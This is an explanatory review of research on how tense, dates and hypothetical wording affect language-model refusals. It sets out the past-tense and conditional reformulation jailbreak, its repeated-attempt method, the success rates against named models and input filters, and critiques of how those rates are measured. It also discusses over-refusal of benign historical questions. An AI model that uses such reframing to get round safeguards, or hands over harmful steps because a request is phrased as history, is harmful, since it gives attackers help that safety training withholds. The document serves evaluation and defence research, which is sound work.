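# Temporal Framing of Requests: Do Language Models Judge Harm by Time Reference?

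## What is temporal framing, and when should it make no difference?

Temporal framing is the placing of a request in the past, the present, the future or a hypothetical time, by means of tense, a date or a setting. The term matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to decline some requests, and researchers have found that one and the same request can meet a refusal in one tense and an answer in another. Take some activity X that a model ought not to teach. A user can ask about it in at least four ways:

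- Direct: "How do I do X?"
- Past: "How did people do X?"
- Future: "How will people do X?"
- Hypothetical: "If someone wanted to do X, how would they go about it?"

If X is dangerous and still works the way it always did, a full answer to any of the four versions could contain the same instructions, so the form of the verb seems a poor basis for deciding who gets them. But the past version may also come from a historian who wants to know who did X and what came of it, and the future version from an analyst who wants to know whether X is becoming more common. A model that refuses all four versions fails both of them. Whether the four should get the same response therefore depends on what information the answer would provide, which the wording of the requests leaves open.

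### Five devices under one name

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, compared direct requests with past and future versions, calling the past versions historical and the future ones hypothetical. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, used much the same labels in an audit of English and Hausa, a West African language, and added a condition mixing past and future in a single question. These labels group together at least five devices, which are easier to tell apart when the request is about the heel of a sock.

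| Device | Harmless example | What a sincere answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical tense | "How did knitters turn the heel of a sock?" | The steps, which still work |
| A named date | "How did knitters turn a heel in 1900?" | The steps, perhaps with period yarn and needles |
| A historical setting | A long conversation about Victorian households that arrives at heels near the end | Whatever the last question asks for |
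| A forecast | "How will people make sock heels in 2040?" | Trends and guesses, mostly about machines |
| A conditional or imagined case | "If a castaway had wool and needles, how would she turn a heel?" | The steps again |

Unlike the other requests, a request for a forecast can be answered honestly without giving any instructions. A hypothetical question asks what someone would do, which usually means a method, and it doesn't ask for a prediction. Calling future questions "hypothetical" therefore combines two kinds of question that can call for quite different answers.

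Tense and date also tend to appear together. Some of the sample rewrites that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave their rewriting model pair a past-tense verb with a recent period. In Said and Sani's sample past-tense item, an opening phrase sets the question five years back while the verb stays in the present. When a model answers a prompt like that, either the date or the tense alone may have caused the answer. The effect of a historical setting is even harder to isolate, because the final question may carry no time marker of its own. Said and Sani mention an attack framework of this kind called TombRaider, which embeds harmful questions in an educational, historical context.

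### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, some of which describes harmful activities. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, either by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with refusals or by rewarding it for declining. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides the refusals in such training data into a stock statement of non-compliance and a rationale that names what is wrong with the request. The rationale can be generic, or it can state the requested action and identify the harmful part. This difference matters for temporal framing because a model that has learned only to produce a stock phrase after certain kinds of wording has had little chance to learn what makes a request harmful.

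No training set can hold every wording of every harmful request, so developers depend on generalization from a few examples of each. A jailbreak is a prompt for which the generalization fails and the model gives help it was trained to refuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion write the attacker's task as a search. Given a harmful request *R*, find a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *R*) = YES,

where LLM(*P*) is the model's answer to the prompt and the judge is a person, model or rule that labels answers safe or unsafe. The second argument is *R*, the original direct request. If the attacker sends a past-tense question, the judge still asks whether the reply serves the person who wanted the present-tense instructions. A reply that tells a good story about the past and gives no usable method should count as safe, at least if the judge does its job.

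Researchers summarize such tests with an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the figure usually gives the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests, allowed 20 rewritten attempts at each, and counted a request as a success if at least one attempt drew an unsafe reply.

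The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 64%. If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 18% in twenty attempts and 98% in 392, the limit in one study. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this effect without altering the prompts. They took 160 prompts from an earlier study, which had reported a 31% success rate on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat from one response to each prompt. They sent each prompt to the same model fifty times, with the randomness of its output turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once (their judge was similar to the original one, but not identical). So comparing one try at a direct request with twenty tries at its past-tense version would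 mix the effect of tense with the effect of repeated attempts.

Said and Sani use another measure, the share of all responses that the judge marked unsafe. Each model gave one response to each version of a prompt, so a difference between their percentages and a best-of-twenty figure is not evidence of progress or decline.

Judges make errors too, and the errors need not be even. Let α be the true rate of unsafe answers. The rate a judge reports will on average be

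(share of unsafe answers it catches) × α + (share of safe answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both produce unsafe answers half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers but also flags 30% of the safe ones, so it reports an unsafe rate of 60%. On the second, it flags answers less readily and reports 46%. The same arithmetic would apply to a comparison between two tenses. A judge that tends to mistake historical narrative for instruction, or instruction for narrative, could create a gap between past and present tense where the model has none, or hide a real one.

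A high success rate also means little if the requests were harmless to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten prompts in the set of 160 that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses an acceptable request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it as the refusal rate on 100 borderline but benign requests, chosen to match the topics of the harmful ones. A model can bring its attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so neither rate is very informative without the other. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company writes that an unhelpful response is not automatically safe.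 It wants Claude to avoid refusing to engage with clearly hypothetical scenarios and judging a request harmful from "superficial features rather than careful consideration". A past-tense verb is a superficial feature, and so is an alarming noun in a historian's question.

### What an answer adds

Calling a request harmful is a claim about what someone could do with the answer. The usual term for this is uplift, which is how much an answer adds to a person's ability to cause real harm, beyond what they could already do. Uplift is therefore measured against a baseline. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) computes it for a whole AI assistant by subtracting the estimated risk without the assistant from the estimated risk once it is available with its safeguards in place. A company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets a similar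 baseline for weapons, counting only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". The policy proposes measuring that help with controlled trials that compare a group with the model to a group without it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes several ways attackers can become more capable: each attack can be more likely to succeed, they can launch more attacks, or they can go after bigger or better defended victims.

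All of these measures apply to systems or scenarios, and nobody can run a controlled trial on every reply. To judge single answers, people who write rules and label data mostly rely on operational detail, which they can see in the text. This is content specific enough to act on, as opposed to narrative, causes or consequences. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on intended model behavior, forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for harmful activities (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, a request for an illegal drug recipe, the model may not give quantities, temperatures or durations, but it may give a general overview of the substance, its dangers and its legal status.

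*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether a model becomes more willing to grant a small request after it has refused a large one. It makes a similar distinction based on what a fully cooperative answer would provide, and calls a request inert if the answer would be only a verdict with nothing to use. Among refused requests from public benchmarks that were classified unanimously, 91.7% were operational rather than inert.

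Operational detail is an imperfect proxy for uplift. Precise steps give little uplift if they are already widely available in library books. A strategic hint without any steps might help an expert a lot, which is perhaps why OpenAI's rule also covers "strategic insights". Still, the proxy works well enough for most ordinary questions, and it distinguishes between requests on the same topic.

The sock example shows how, with practical help standing in for uplift. A good answer to "Why did sock knitting spread?" would cover trade, wages and fashion, and wouldn't teach anyone to turn a heel. A good answer to "How do I turn a heel?" would give stitch counts and the points at which to reverse direction. The topic is the same, but the practical help is very different. "How did knitters turn a heel in 1900?" changes the tense of the second question and adds a date, but a good answer would still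 let the reader finish the sock.

Anthropic gives a more serious pair of examples, both in the present tense. It thinks it is probably fine for Claude to tell people which household chemicals they should not combine and why, since the information is easy to find, useful for safety and "not much of an uplift" to anyone who means harm. A request for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases calls for more hesitation. Uplift is not Anthropic's only criterion, since it would keep some of that hesitation even where the user could find the steps elsewhere, because it thinks handing them over freely does not fit Claude's character.

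### When the time reference should not count

Said and Sani argue that a question about how people built a certain homemade gun in 1990 and a question about how people will build it in 2030 are "functionally identical" in their potential for misuse. This is persuasive for the past version if the old method still works, but it seems hasty for the future version. The claim holds if a reply about 2030 gives today's instructions in the future tense. But the reply could instead discuss new manufacturing tools and changes in the law, and would then have little in common with the answer about 1990. Two requests are equivalent only when they seek the same steps, and changing the tense does not guarantee that they do.

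A date can also change the amount of uplift. Instructions for breaking into a computer system that went out of use decades ago give an attacker very little today. In that case the time reference should affect the model's judgment, because it is evidence of whether the method still works.

Two requests can seek identical steps and still come from different groups of people. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message, and choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 in 1,000 senders of the direct request mean harm, but only 2 in 1,000 senders of the past-tense version do. Answering the past-tense version then has a lower expected harm, even though both answers would help a harmful sender equally. This difference doesn't matter for a weapon that could kill thousands, because even 2 is far too many.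 Anthropic allows that some tasks warrant refusal even if only one sender in a million could misuse them. The difference also doesn't matter for a petty nuisance, where 10 may be tolerable. The tense could change the decision only for harms between these extremes, and there it is weak evidence, because people who mean harm can easily reword a question and will do so once they learn that the past tense gets answers.

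OpenAI makes no allowance for such evidence in the case of the drug recipe, which it prohibits with "no exception for informational or historical questions". The company revised the Model Spec in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention this rule. The rule describes intended behavior, but models can still give the recipe to someone who asks in the past tense or refuse to help a historian who never wanted it.

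Both failures bear on whether the time reference changes how a model responds to two requests that would give the same uplift, and whether it should. A harm judgment is time-invariant if it stays the same when only the time reference changes and the expected harm does not.

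## What did the first comparison of past, present and future tense find?

Research on temporal framing began in July 2024, when Andriushchenko and Flammarion, two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, published the first version of their study, which covered eight language models. They presented it at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2024. The final version, which added two models, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released far stronger ones, so the figures describe the models of that time.

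In Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described earlier in 2024, the attacker asks innocent questions about a subject over several turns of a conversation before asking the harmful one. In some cases, that last question was already about how people did something in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion sent a past-tense question alone, without the earlier turns. They conclude that the past-tense question is often crucial and that the earlier turns may not always be necessary. Their results support the second conclusion, at least for the models they tested. But they didn't run Crescendo with and without its past-tense questions, so it is still unclear how much of its success came from the tense.

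### How the experiment worked

The 100 harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten requests in each of ten categories: harassment, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, privacy violations, expert advice, and government decisions. The categories follow OpenAI's usage policy. Most of the requests were written for the benchmark, and the rest came from older collections.

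Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already fairly old, rewrite each request as a question in the past tense. They thought the task was too simple to need a better model. Their instructions included three sample rewrites and encouraged the model to be creative. They ran both the rewriting model and the model under test at a temperature of one, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output, so each of the 20 attempts at a request could produce a different question and a different answer.

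GPT-4 then rated each answer against the original request on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant a full and direct violation. To check that the results didn't depend on one judge, the researchers also judged the answers with Meta's Llama-3 70B and with a simple rule that looks for stock refusal phrases. Afterwards they repeated the experiment with questions in the future tense.

The researchers wanted to show a gap in what refusal training covers, not build the strongest possible attack, so they left out some known tricks that could have raised the success rates further, such as instructions about how the reply should begin. A determined attacker would probably have succeeded more often than they did.

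### Results by tense

These are the attack success rates according to the GPT-4 judge. The last column is the past-tense rate minus the future-tense rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | Past | Future | Past minus future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (Meta) | 0% | 27% | 11% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0% | 53% | 5% | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0% | 74% | 25% | 49 |
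| Gemma-2 9B (Google) | 0% | 74% | 59% | 15 |
| Phi-3-Mini (Microsoft) | 6% | 82% | 39% | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1% | 83% | 42% | 41 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1% | 88% | 61% | 27 |
| R2D2 (academic) | 23% | 98% | 94% | 4 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 3% | 84% | 45% | 39 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 2% | 78% | 56% | 22 |

On average, the first eight models gave unsafe answers to about 4% of direct requests, 72% of past-tense requests and 42% of future-tense requests. On most models, future-tense requests got unsafe answers much more often than direct ones. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave unsafe answers to about half of the past-tense requests and almost none of the future-tense ones.

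Past-tense requests succeeded more often than future-tense requests on every model, but on R2D2 the difference was only four requests out of 100, which could easily be chance. Nearly all requests to R2D2 succeeded in both tenses, which left little room for a difference. The other two judges' ratings gave the future tense a higher success rate on R2D2, by nine and eight points. On the other nine models, the past tense was more effective according to all three judges, though the success rates often differed between judges.

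Llama-3 8B resisted past-tense requests best, but the comparison isn't quite even. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave it a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) that Meta wrote for Llama 2, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. The other models had only their default system prompts, or none. Some of Llama-3 8B's resistance may therefore come from the instructions rather than its training.

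The study covers over-refusal in much less detail. Llama-3 8B, the model that best resisted the past tense, also refused 19% of the borderline but acceptable requests, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers don't report how often any model refused an innocent question about history. The low success rates are therefore hard to interpret, because a model could achieve them either by recognizing which historical questions are dangerous or by refusing whenever the topic sounds alarming.

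GPT-4o complied with past-tense requests more often than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The reverse was true for an older attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in which a computer searches for a string of characters that makes a model less likely to refuse a request when the string is added to it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested both models with GCG strings from the JailbreakBench paper that had been optimized on an open model, Vicuna. According to the Llama-3 judge, the strings worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o, while the past tense worked for 47% and 65%. The researchers infer that developers can patch the attacks they know about while their models stay vulnerable to new ones.

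R2D2 fits this reading. Its makers trained it specifically to withstand GCG, and it had the highest rate in every column. But it also answered 23% of the direct requests, so its refusals were already weak, and the study didn't include a version of R2D2 without the special training for comparison.

The rates rose further with more attempts. When the researchers allowed 100 attempts per request on a different set of 50 harmful requests, the past tense succeeded with GPT-4o on all 50. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, re-ran 30 published attacks, including this one, under their original settings, and only two of the others fell more than ten points short of the reported rate. Garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, now includes past-tense and future-tense checks, with the 2024 study cited as their source.

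### How many times did the researchers send the direct request?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe 20 attempts at each rewritten request, but they never state whether they also sent each direct request 20 times. This gap in the figures for direct requests affects how to read the rest of the table. Their abstract contrasts "direct requests" with "20 past-tense reformulation attempts", which suggests one try for each direct request but doesn't confirm it.

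If they tried only once, part of the increase would come from repetition, as with the prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues sent fifty times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for direct requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. In their main benchmark, a judge built on Qwen3 counted no successes for Llama 2 7B on 50 such requests. With 100 responses to each request, it counted a success for half of the requests, though some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

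A rough calculation shows which of the 2024 results repetition could explain. Suppose that tense makes no difference, that every request has the same chance of success on each attempt, and that the researchers tried each direct request once. Let *F* be the success rate after 20 attempts. Then a single attempt fails with probability (1 − *F*)^(1/20), and the probability that all 100 direct requests fail is

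((1 − *F*)^(1/20))^100 = (1 − *F*)^5.

The four models with a direct rate of 0% allow a simple check:

| Result after 20 attempts | Chance of 0% on direct requests if tense made no difference |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, future, 5% | 77% |
| Llama-3 8B, future, 11% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, future, 25% | 24% |
| Llama-3 8B, past, 27% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, past, 53% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma-2 9B, past, 74% | 0.1% |

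Some requests are surely easier than others, which would make the true chances lower than those in the table. So repetition alone could explain the smaller increases, including the entire increase from the future tense on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is a poor explanation for the large ones. The researchers' figures for GPT-4o support this, since the past tense succeeded on 57% of requests at the first attempt, compared with 1% for direct requests.

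The rewriting also changed more than the tense. In the rewriting instructions, the sample requests are commands, such as to write a tutorial, and the sample rewrites are questions about what people did. In the sock example, "Write a guide to turning a heel" would become "How did people turn heels?" If a model refuses the first and answers the second, the change from command to question may be part of the reason. The study could have separated the two effects by also testing present-tense questions such as "How do people turn heels?", but it did not.

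Comparing the past and future rewrites gives better evidence about tense than comparing either with the direct request, because the same model wrote both sets and both had 20 attempts.

### The missing future-tense prompt

The comparison between past and future tense also has a gap. A table in the study's appendix is labeled as the instructions for future-tense rewriting, but it contains the past-tense prompt, word for word, including the same three examples. The mistake was already in the July 2024 version, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't correct it for ICLR.

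It is very likely a copying error in the paper, not an error in the experiment. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had received the past-tense instructions both times, the two sets of results would differ only by chance. A 48-point gap on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then be very unlikely, and the probability of the same set having higher results on all ten models would be about one in five hundred.

Still, the missing text matters, because only some future-tense questions ask for a forecast. "How will people turn the heels of the socks they knit this winter?" invites instructions instead. If the rewriting model mostly asked for forecasts, many answers would contain speculation but nothing to act on, and a judge comparing them with the original request should label them safe. The lower rates for the future tense would then be weak evidence of how readily models refuse.

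Andriushchenko and Flammarion lean towards another explanation, that models treat questions about the past as more benign than questions about the future. Both explanations could be partly true. Telling them apart would require knowing how many of the failed future-tense attempts ended in a refusal and how many in a harmless answer, but the success rate counts both as failures.

### Differences between kinds of harm

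On most of the first eight models, the past tense succeeded on nearly every request about malware and hacking, economic harm, fraud and deception, or government decisions. Its success rates were consistently lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Each category has only ten requests, so a single request changes a model's rate by ten points and small differences between categories mean little, but this pattern held across models.

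Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. They consider this explanation probable but didn't test it, for example by replacing those words and trying again. If they are right, the models' better record in these categories doesn't show better judgment, and a model that reacts to such words would also refuse a historian who has to use them.

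They also noticed that the past tense tended to fail when a request was very specific, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and to work when the request called for general knowledge, such as a recipe. This suggests a second explanation for the differences between categories. Some harmful requests ask for a method, and an account of how people did something can contain the steps. Others ask for a finished text, which a question about the past often won't produce. For example, if someone rewrites a harmless request for a poem praising the new village bakery as a question about how people praised village bakeries, they will probably get a short essay about such poems rather than a poem.

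Requests for a finished text are probably common under harassment and disinformation, where the harm often lies in a message that someone could send or publish. The lower rates there may be partly due to rewritten questions that no longer ask for that text. Counting the two kinds of failure separately would help here too, because conspicuous words would lead to refusals, while losing the request for a text would lead to answers that miss the point.

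### Reasoning models and input filters

For the final version of the study, the researchers added OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, early reasoning models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had trained them to consider its usage policies in this reasoning and reported large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests. One might expect this reasoning to help the models recognize that putting a request in the past tense changes very little.

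The past tense had a success rate of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, about the same as on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The future tense had success rates of 45% and 56%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read the summaries of the reasoning that OpenAI shows to users. In successful cases, the summary would mention that the request might be harmful, but the model would often answer anyway because the question was about history. The models apparently detected the danger but gave the time reference too much weight, which is a different failure from missing the danger altogether. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the researchers gave only their impressions of the summaries and no count.

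The o1 models' answers were also less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest. The researchers note that many answers were general, such as advice on how to write a certain kind of article when the original request was for the article itself, and that the models did not always give a detailed recipe. They add that some answers counted as successes would not be jailbreaks under OpenAI's own definition. So 84% is best read as the share of requests for which the GPT-4 judge flagged at least one answer, and the share that produced real help was probably lower.

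OpenAI had also placed input filters in front of the o1 models to check requests and block some before the models saw them. On average, the filters blocked 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. The researchers had no access to the filters and had chosen the wording for another purpose, so the lower block rate for past-tense requests was a side effect.

The filter figures avoid two weaknesses of the main results. They are shares of the requests sent, so they don't grow with the number of attempts. Nobody has to judge an answer either, since a request either passes or doesn't. The figures also show that wording affected filtering as well as the models' own refusals. They don't isolate the effect of tense, though, because the past-tense requests were again questions, while the direct ones were commands.

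The filters also make the o1 models' low success rates for direct requests harder to interpret. If the researchers counted a blocked request as a failure, which they don't specify, then only about 22 of the 100 direct requests reached the model. Two or three successes among 22 would be a rate of roughly 9% to 14%, assuming one try at each. In that case, the models themselves refused direct requests less reliably than the table suggests, and the filters accounted for much of the low rate.

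It isn't clear how many past-tense questions a filter should block, because the filter processes only the question and can't check whether the answer would be a story or instructions. Letting more of these questions through is reasonable if many come from people who want the story and a later step catches the instructions. Every past-tense question in this test was a rewritten harmful request, so the 73% that passed the filter went on to models whose own refusals failed at least once for about four requests in five.

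## Do newer models still respond differently to past, future and hypothetical requests?

The weakness that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found also appeared in a deployed product. In January 2025, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*. The notice described how requests given a historical setting could get past ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI has since mitigated the problem.

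In December 2025, Said and Sani published a more systematic test of time references on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, which were among the strongest models at the time. All three gave many more unsafe answers about the past than about the present. On average, they gave fewer unsafe answers about the future than about the present, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

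### How the audit worked

Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful requests about threats in West Africa and called the collection HausaSafety. Twenty concern financial crime, 15 social engineering (which here includes exam cheating and tampering with utility meters), 15 violence (including homemade guns), and 10 election interference and social media manipulation.

They put each request into the present, the past, the future and a mixture of past and future. Native Hausa speakers drafted the Hausa versions so that they would not read like translations. This gave 480 prompts (60 requests, four time conditions, two languages). Each of the three models answered every prompt once, for a total of 1,440 answers.

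Every version got exactly one try, so repetition can't explain a difference between tenses, as it could have in the 2024 experiment. In the sample items, the direct request is already a "how to" phrase rather than a command, so the past version changes less of the sentence than it did in 2024. But the past and future samples still change more than the tense, because they also add a date and mention the people who do the thing. The mixed sample ends by asking about today, which makes it a present-tense request with a long introduction.

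These are the shares of answers that the judge marked unsafe. Each cell for a single model and language covers 60 answers.

| Model and language | Present | Past | Future | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 70.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 66.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 86.7% |
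| Claude 4.5 Opus, English | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, Hausa | 51.7% | 78.3% | 23.3% | 68.3% |
| All answers | 60.0% | 84.4% | 42.8% | 71.9% |

Said and Sani report a risk ratio of 1.41 for the past tense, meaning that unsafe answers were 41% more common than in the present tense. The ratio could not have exceeded 1.67 because 60% of direct requests already got unsafe answers, so the effect may be less modest than it seems next to the 2024 results.

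### Is the future tense really safer?

Results vary a lot around the averages. In English, GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 61.7% of present-tense requests and 63.3% of future-tense ones, a difference of one answer out of 60. It gave safe answers to only 16.7% of past-tense requests.

Sixty answers per cell is not many. For a true unsafe rate *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/60),

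which is about 13 points either way when *p* is near one half, and 7 to 9 points for the most extreme cells in the table. The margin for a difference between two cells is larger, up to about 18 points, if one treats the cells as independent. They aren't quite independent, because the same 60 requests appear in each. A better calculation would need the number of requests whose label changed with the tense, which Said and Sani don't report.

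The past-tense effect holds up well even with these rough margins. Unsafe answers rose by 15 to 45 points in all six combinations of model and language. The smallest increases are near the limit of what chance alone could produce, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every combination.

The protective effect of the future tense is less certain. Two of the six drops are clearly outside the margin, at 27 points for GPT-5.1 and 28 for Claude 4.5 Opus, both in Hausa. None of the three English drops is outside it. Across the three models, the future tense produced 20 more safe answers than the present tense in English and 42 more in Hausa, out of 180 in each case. The English difference is suggestive, but the "Future Shield Effect" that Said and Sani describe comes mostly from the Hausa prompts.

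A higher safe rate for the future tense doesn't show that the models were more cautious, because harmless speculation gets the same label as a refusal, as it did in the 2024 study. Said and Sani nonetheless write that future-tense questions triggered "hyper-conservative refusals", and they suspect that an unfamiliar language and an uncertain future both made Claude more cautious.

An answer can also count as safe because the model misunderstood the question, which seems more likely in Hausa than in English. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in seven African languages by putting answers that neither refused nor did what the request asked in a third category, "deflected". On 343 harmful requests set in Africa, GPT-5.2 deflected 7.6% in English and 8.2% in Hausa, and Claude Opus 4.8 deflected 10.2% in English and 11.4% in Hausa. If the slightly older models in the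 audit understood Hausa about as well, misunderstanding explains little of the difference between the languages.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, labeled the answers. Its instructions were strict and fairly well suited to comparing tenses. Even when the subject was described as historical or hypothetical, the model was supposed to mark an answer unsafe if it contained historical information detailed enough to cause harm today, gave partial instructions that a reader could complete, or began with a disclaimer and then helped anyway.

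Two human experts checked 270 of the answers, and the judge's label matched the human one in 234 cases, or 86.7%. Of the 36 errors, 26 were unsafe answers that the judge had marked safe. Said and Sani's figures imply that the humans found about 195 unsafe answers, so the judge missed about 13% of them. Said and Sani report a false negative rate of 9.6% and write that the judge misses one violation in ten, but 9.6% is the share of all 270 answers, including the safe ones. The judge also wrongly marked about 13% of the safe answers unsafe (10 of roughly 75).

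Suppose that the judge made these errors equally often in every tense. The formula for a judge's reported rate, solved for the true rate, then gives

true unsafe rate = (reported rate − 13.3%) / (86.7% − 13.3%).

The correction raises the past-tense rate from 84% to about 97% and the present-tense rate from 60% to about 64%, but lowers the future-tense rate from 43% to about 40%. So Said and Sani are right to call their unsafe rates lower bounds for the past and the present, but probably not for the future. The correction also widens the gap between the tenses, but that conclusion depends on the assumption, and they don't break down the judge's errors by tense. If the judge was worse at recognizing instructions inside a historical account, or too quick to flag such accounts, the correction would be different.

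They also do not report the judge's agreement with humans for each language. It may be lower in Hausa, where Akinode and colleagues found that three judge models agreed with the human majority on only 70% to 76% of answers. Those three judges had to choose between three labels, which is harder than choosing between two.

The Gemini judge may also have been too lenient towards Gemini 3 Pro. Said and Sani had GPT-4o label 150 of the answers again. Both judges labeled 40% of Claude's answers safe, but the Gemini judge labeled 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o labeled 18% of them safe. If the 150 answers were evenly divided among the three models, the difference is four answers, which is a reason for caution but not a firm finding. Such a bias would matter mostly for ranking the models, because a judge equally lenient towards Gemini in every tense would still find the difference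 between past and present.

### Why the 2024 and 2025 figures can't be compared

The newer models gave unsafe answers to 60% of direct requests, while most models in the 2024 study did so for 0% to 3%. This difference doesn't establish that models have become worse at refusing direct requests, because the two studies used different requests and different standards. The 2024 study also counted the best of 20 attempts for past-tense requests.

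Akinode and colleagues translated the same benchmark requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used and sent them directly to recent models. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of them in English and 4% in Hausa, and Claude Opus 4.8 to 2% and 3%. The 343 requests about African settings should be harder, because the researchers had removed those that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 9.3% of these in English and 9.6% in Hausa, and Claude Opus 4.8 to 19.8% and 13.4%.

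These models are somewhat newer than the ones in the audit and may be better at refusing, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 38% for GPT-5.1 and 1% for GPT-5.2 in English. The choice of requests probably explains a good part of it. Some of the HausaSafety requests, such as those about cheating in exams, are milder than requests about malware or physical violence, and developers may not have trained their models to refuse them. Akinode and colleagues also used a stricter standard, counting an answer only if it substantively fulfilled the harmful intent of the request, while the HausaSafety judge counted partial help as well.

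The three models in the audit often failed on the same prompts. All three gave unsafe answers to 200 of the 480 prompts, compared with about 129 if they had failed independently at the same overall rates. Some of the overlap occurred because all three did badly on past-tense prompts. The rest may be because developers generally don't treat some requests as harmful enough to refuse.

The milder requests also make it harder to say which answers were mistakes. A teacher has good reasons to ask how students used to cheat, and a useful reply would include some detail. All 60 requests in the audit were meant to be harmful, and Said and Sani didn't test acceptable questions about the same subjects. The audit therefore measures how often the models gave too much help, but not how often they would refuse acceptable questions like the teacher's.

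### Hypothetical requests

Said and Sani conclude that models handle hypothetical scenarios with more caution, but their evidence comes from questions about the future. The audit didn't test questions about what someone would do, and a later experiment with conditional wording found the opposite result.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model rewrite the 100 harmful commands from JailbreakBench in seven other grammatical forms, including a conditional and separate questions in the present, past and future tense. They sent every version, including the original commands, ten times to each of 16 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with up to 70 billion parameters. They counted a request as a success if at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

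The conditional version had the highest success rate on all 16 models. Its increase over the commands ranged from 15 points on Tulu-3 70B to 71 points on Apertus 8B. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, and in three of the eight model families the larger version had the bigger increase. WildGuard, the model used as the judge, matched human labels on 91.7% of 120 answers. In nine of its ten errors it labeled compliance as refusal, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

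For two small models, Google's Gemma-2 2B and a Llama-3.1 8B model that the researchers trained on examples of refusals, they report results for each form separately. The harmful requests in those training examples were all commands.

| Form of the request | Gemma-2 2B, harmful answers to 100 requests | Llama-3.1 8B, success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 0% |
| Question in the present tense | 11 | 38% |
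| Question in the future tense | 12 | 40% |
| Question in the past tense | 17 | 58% |
| Conditional | 24 | 85% |

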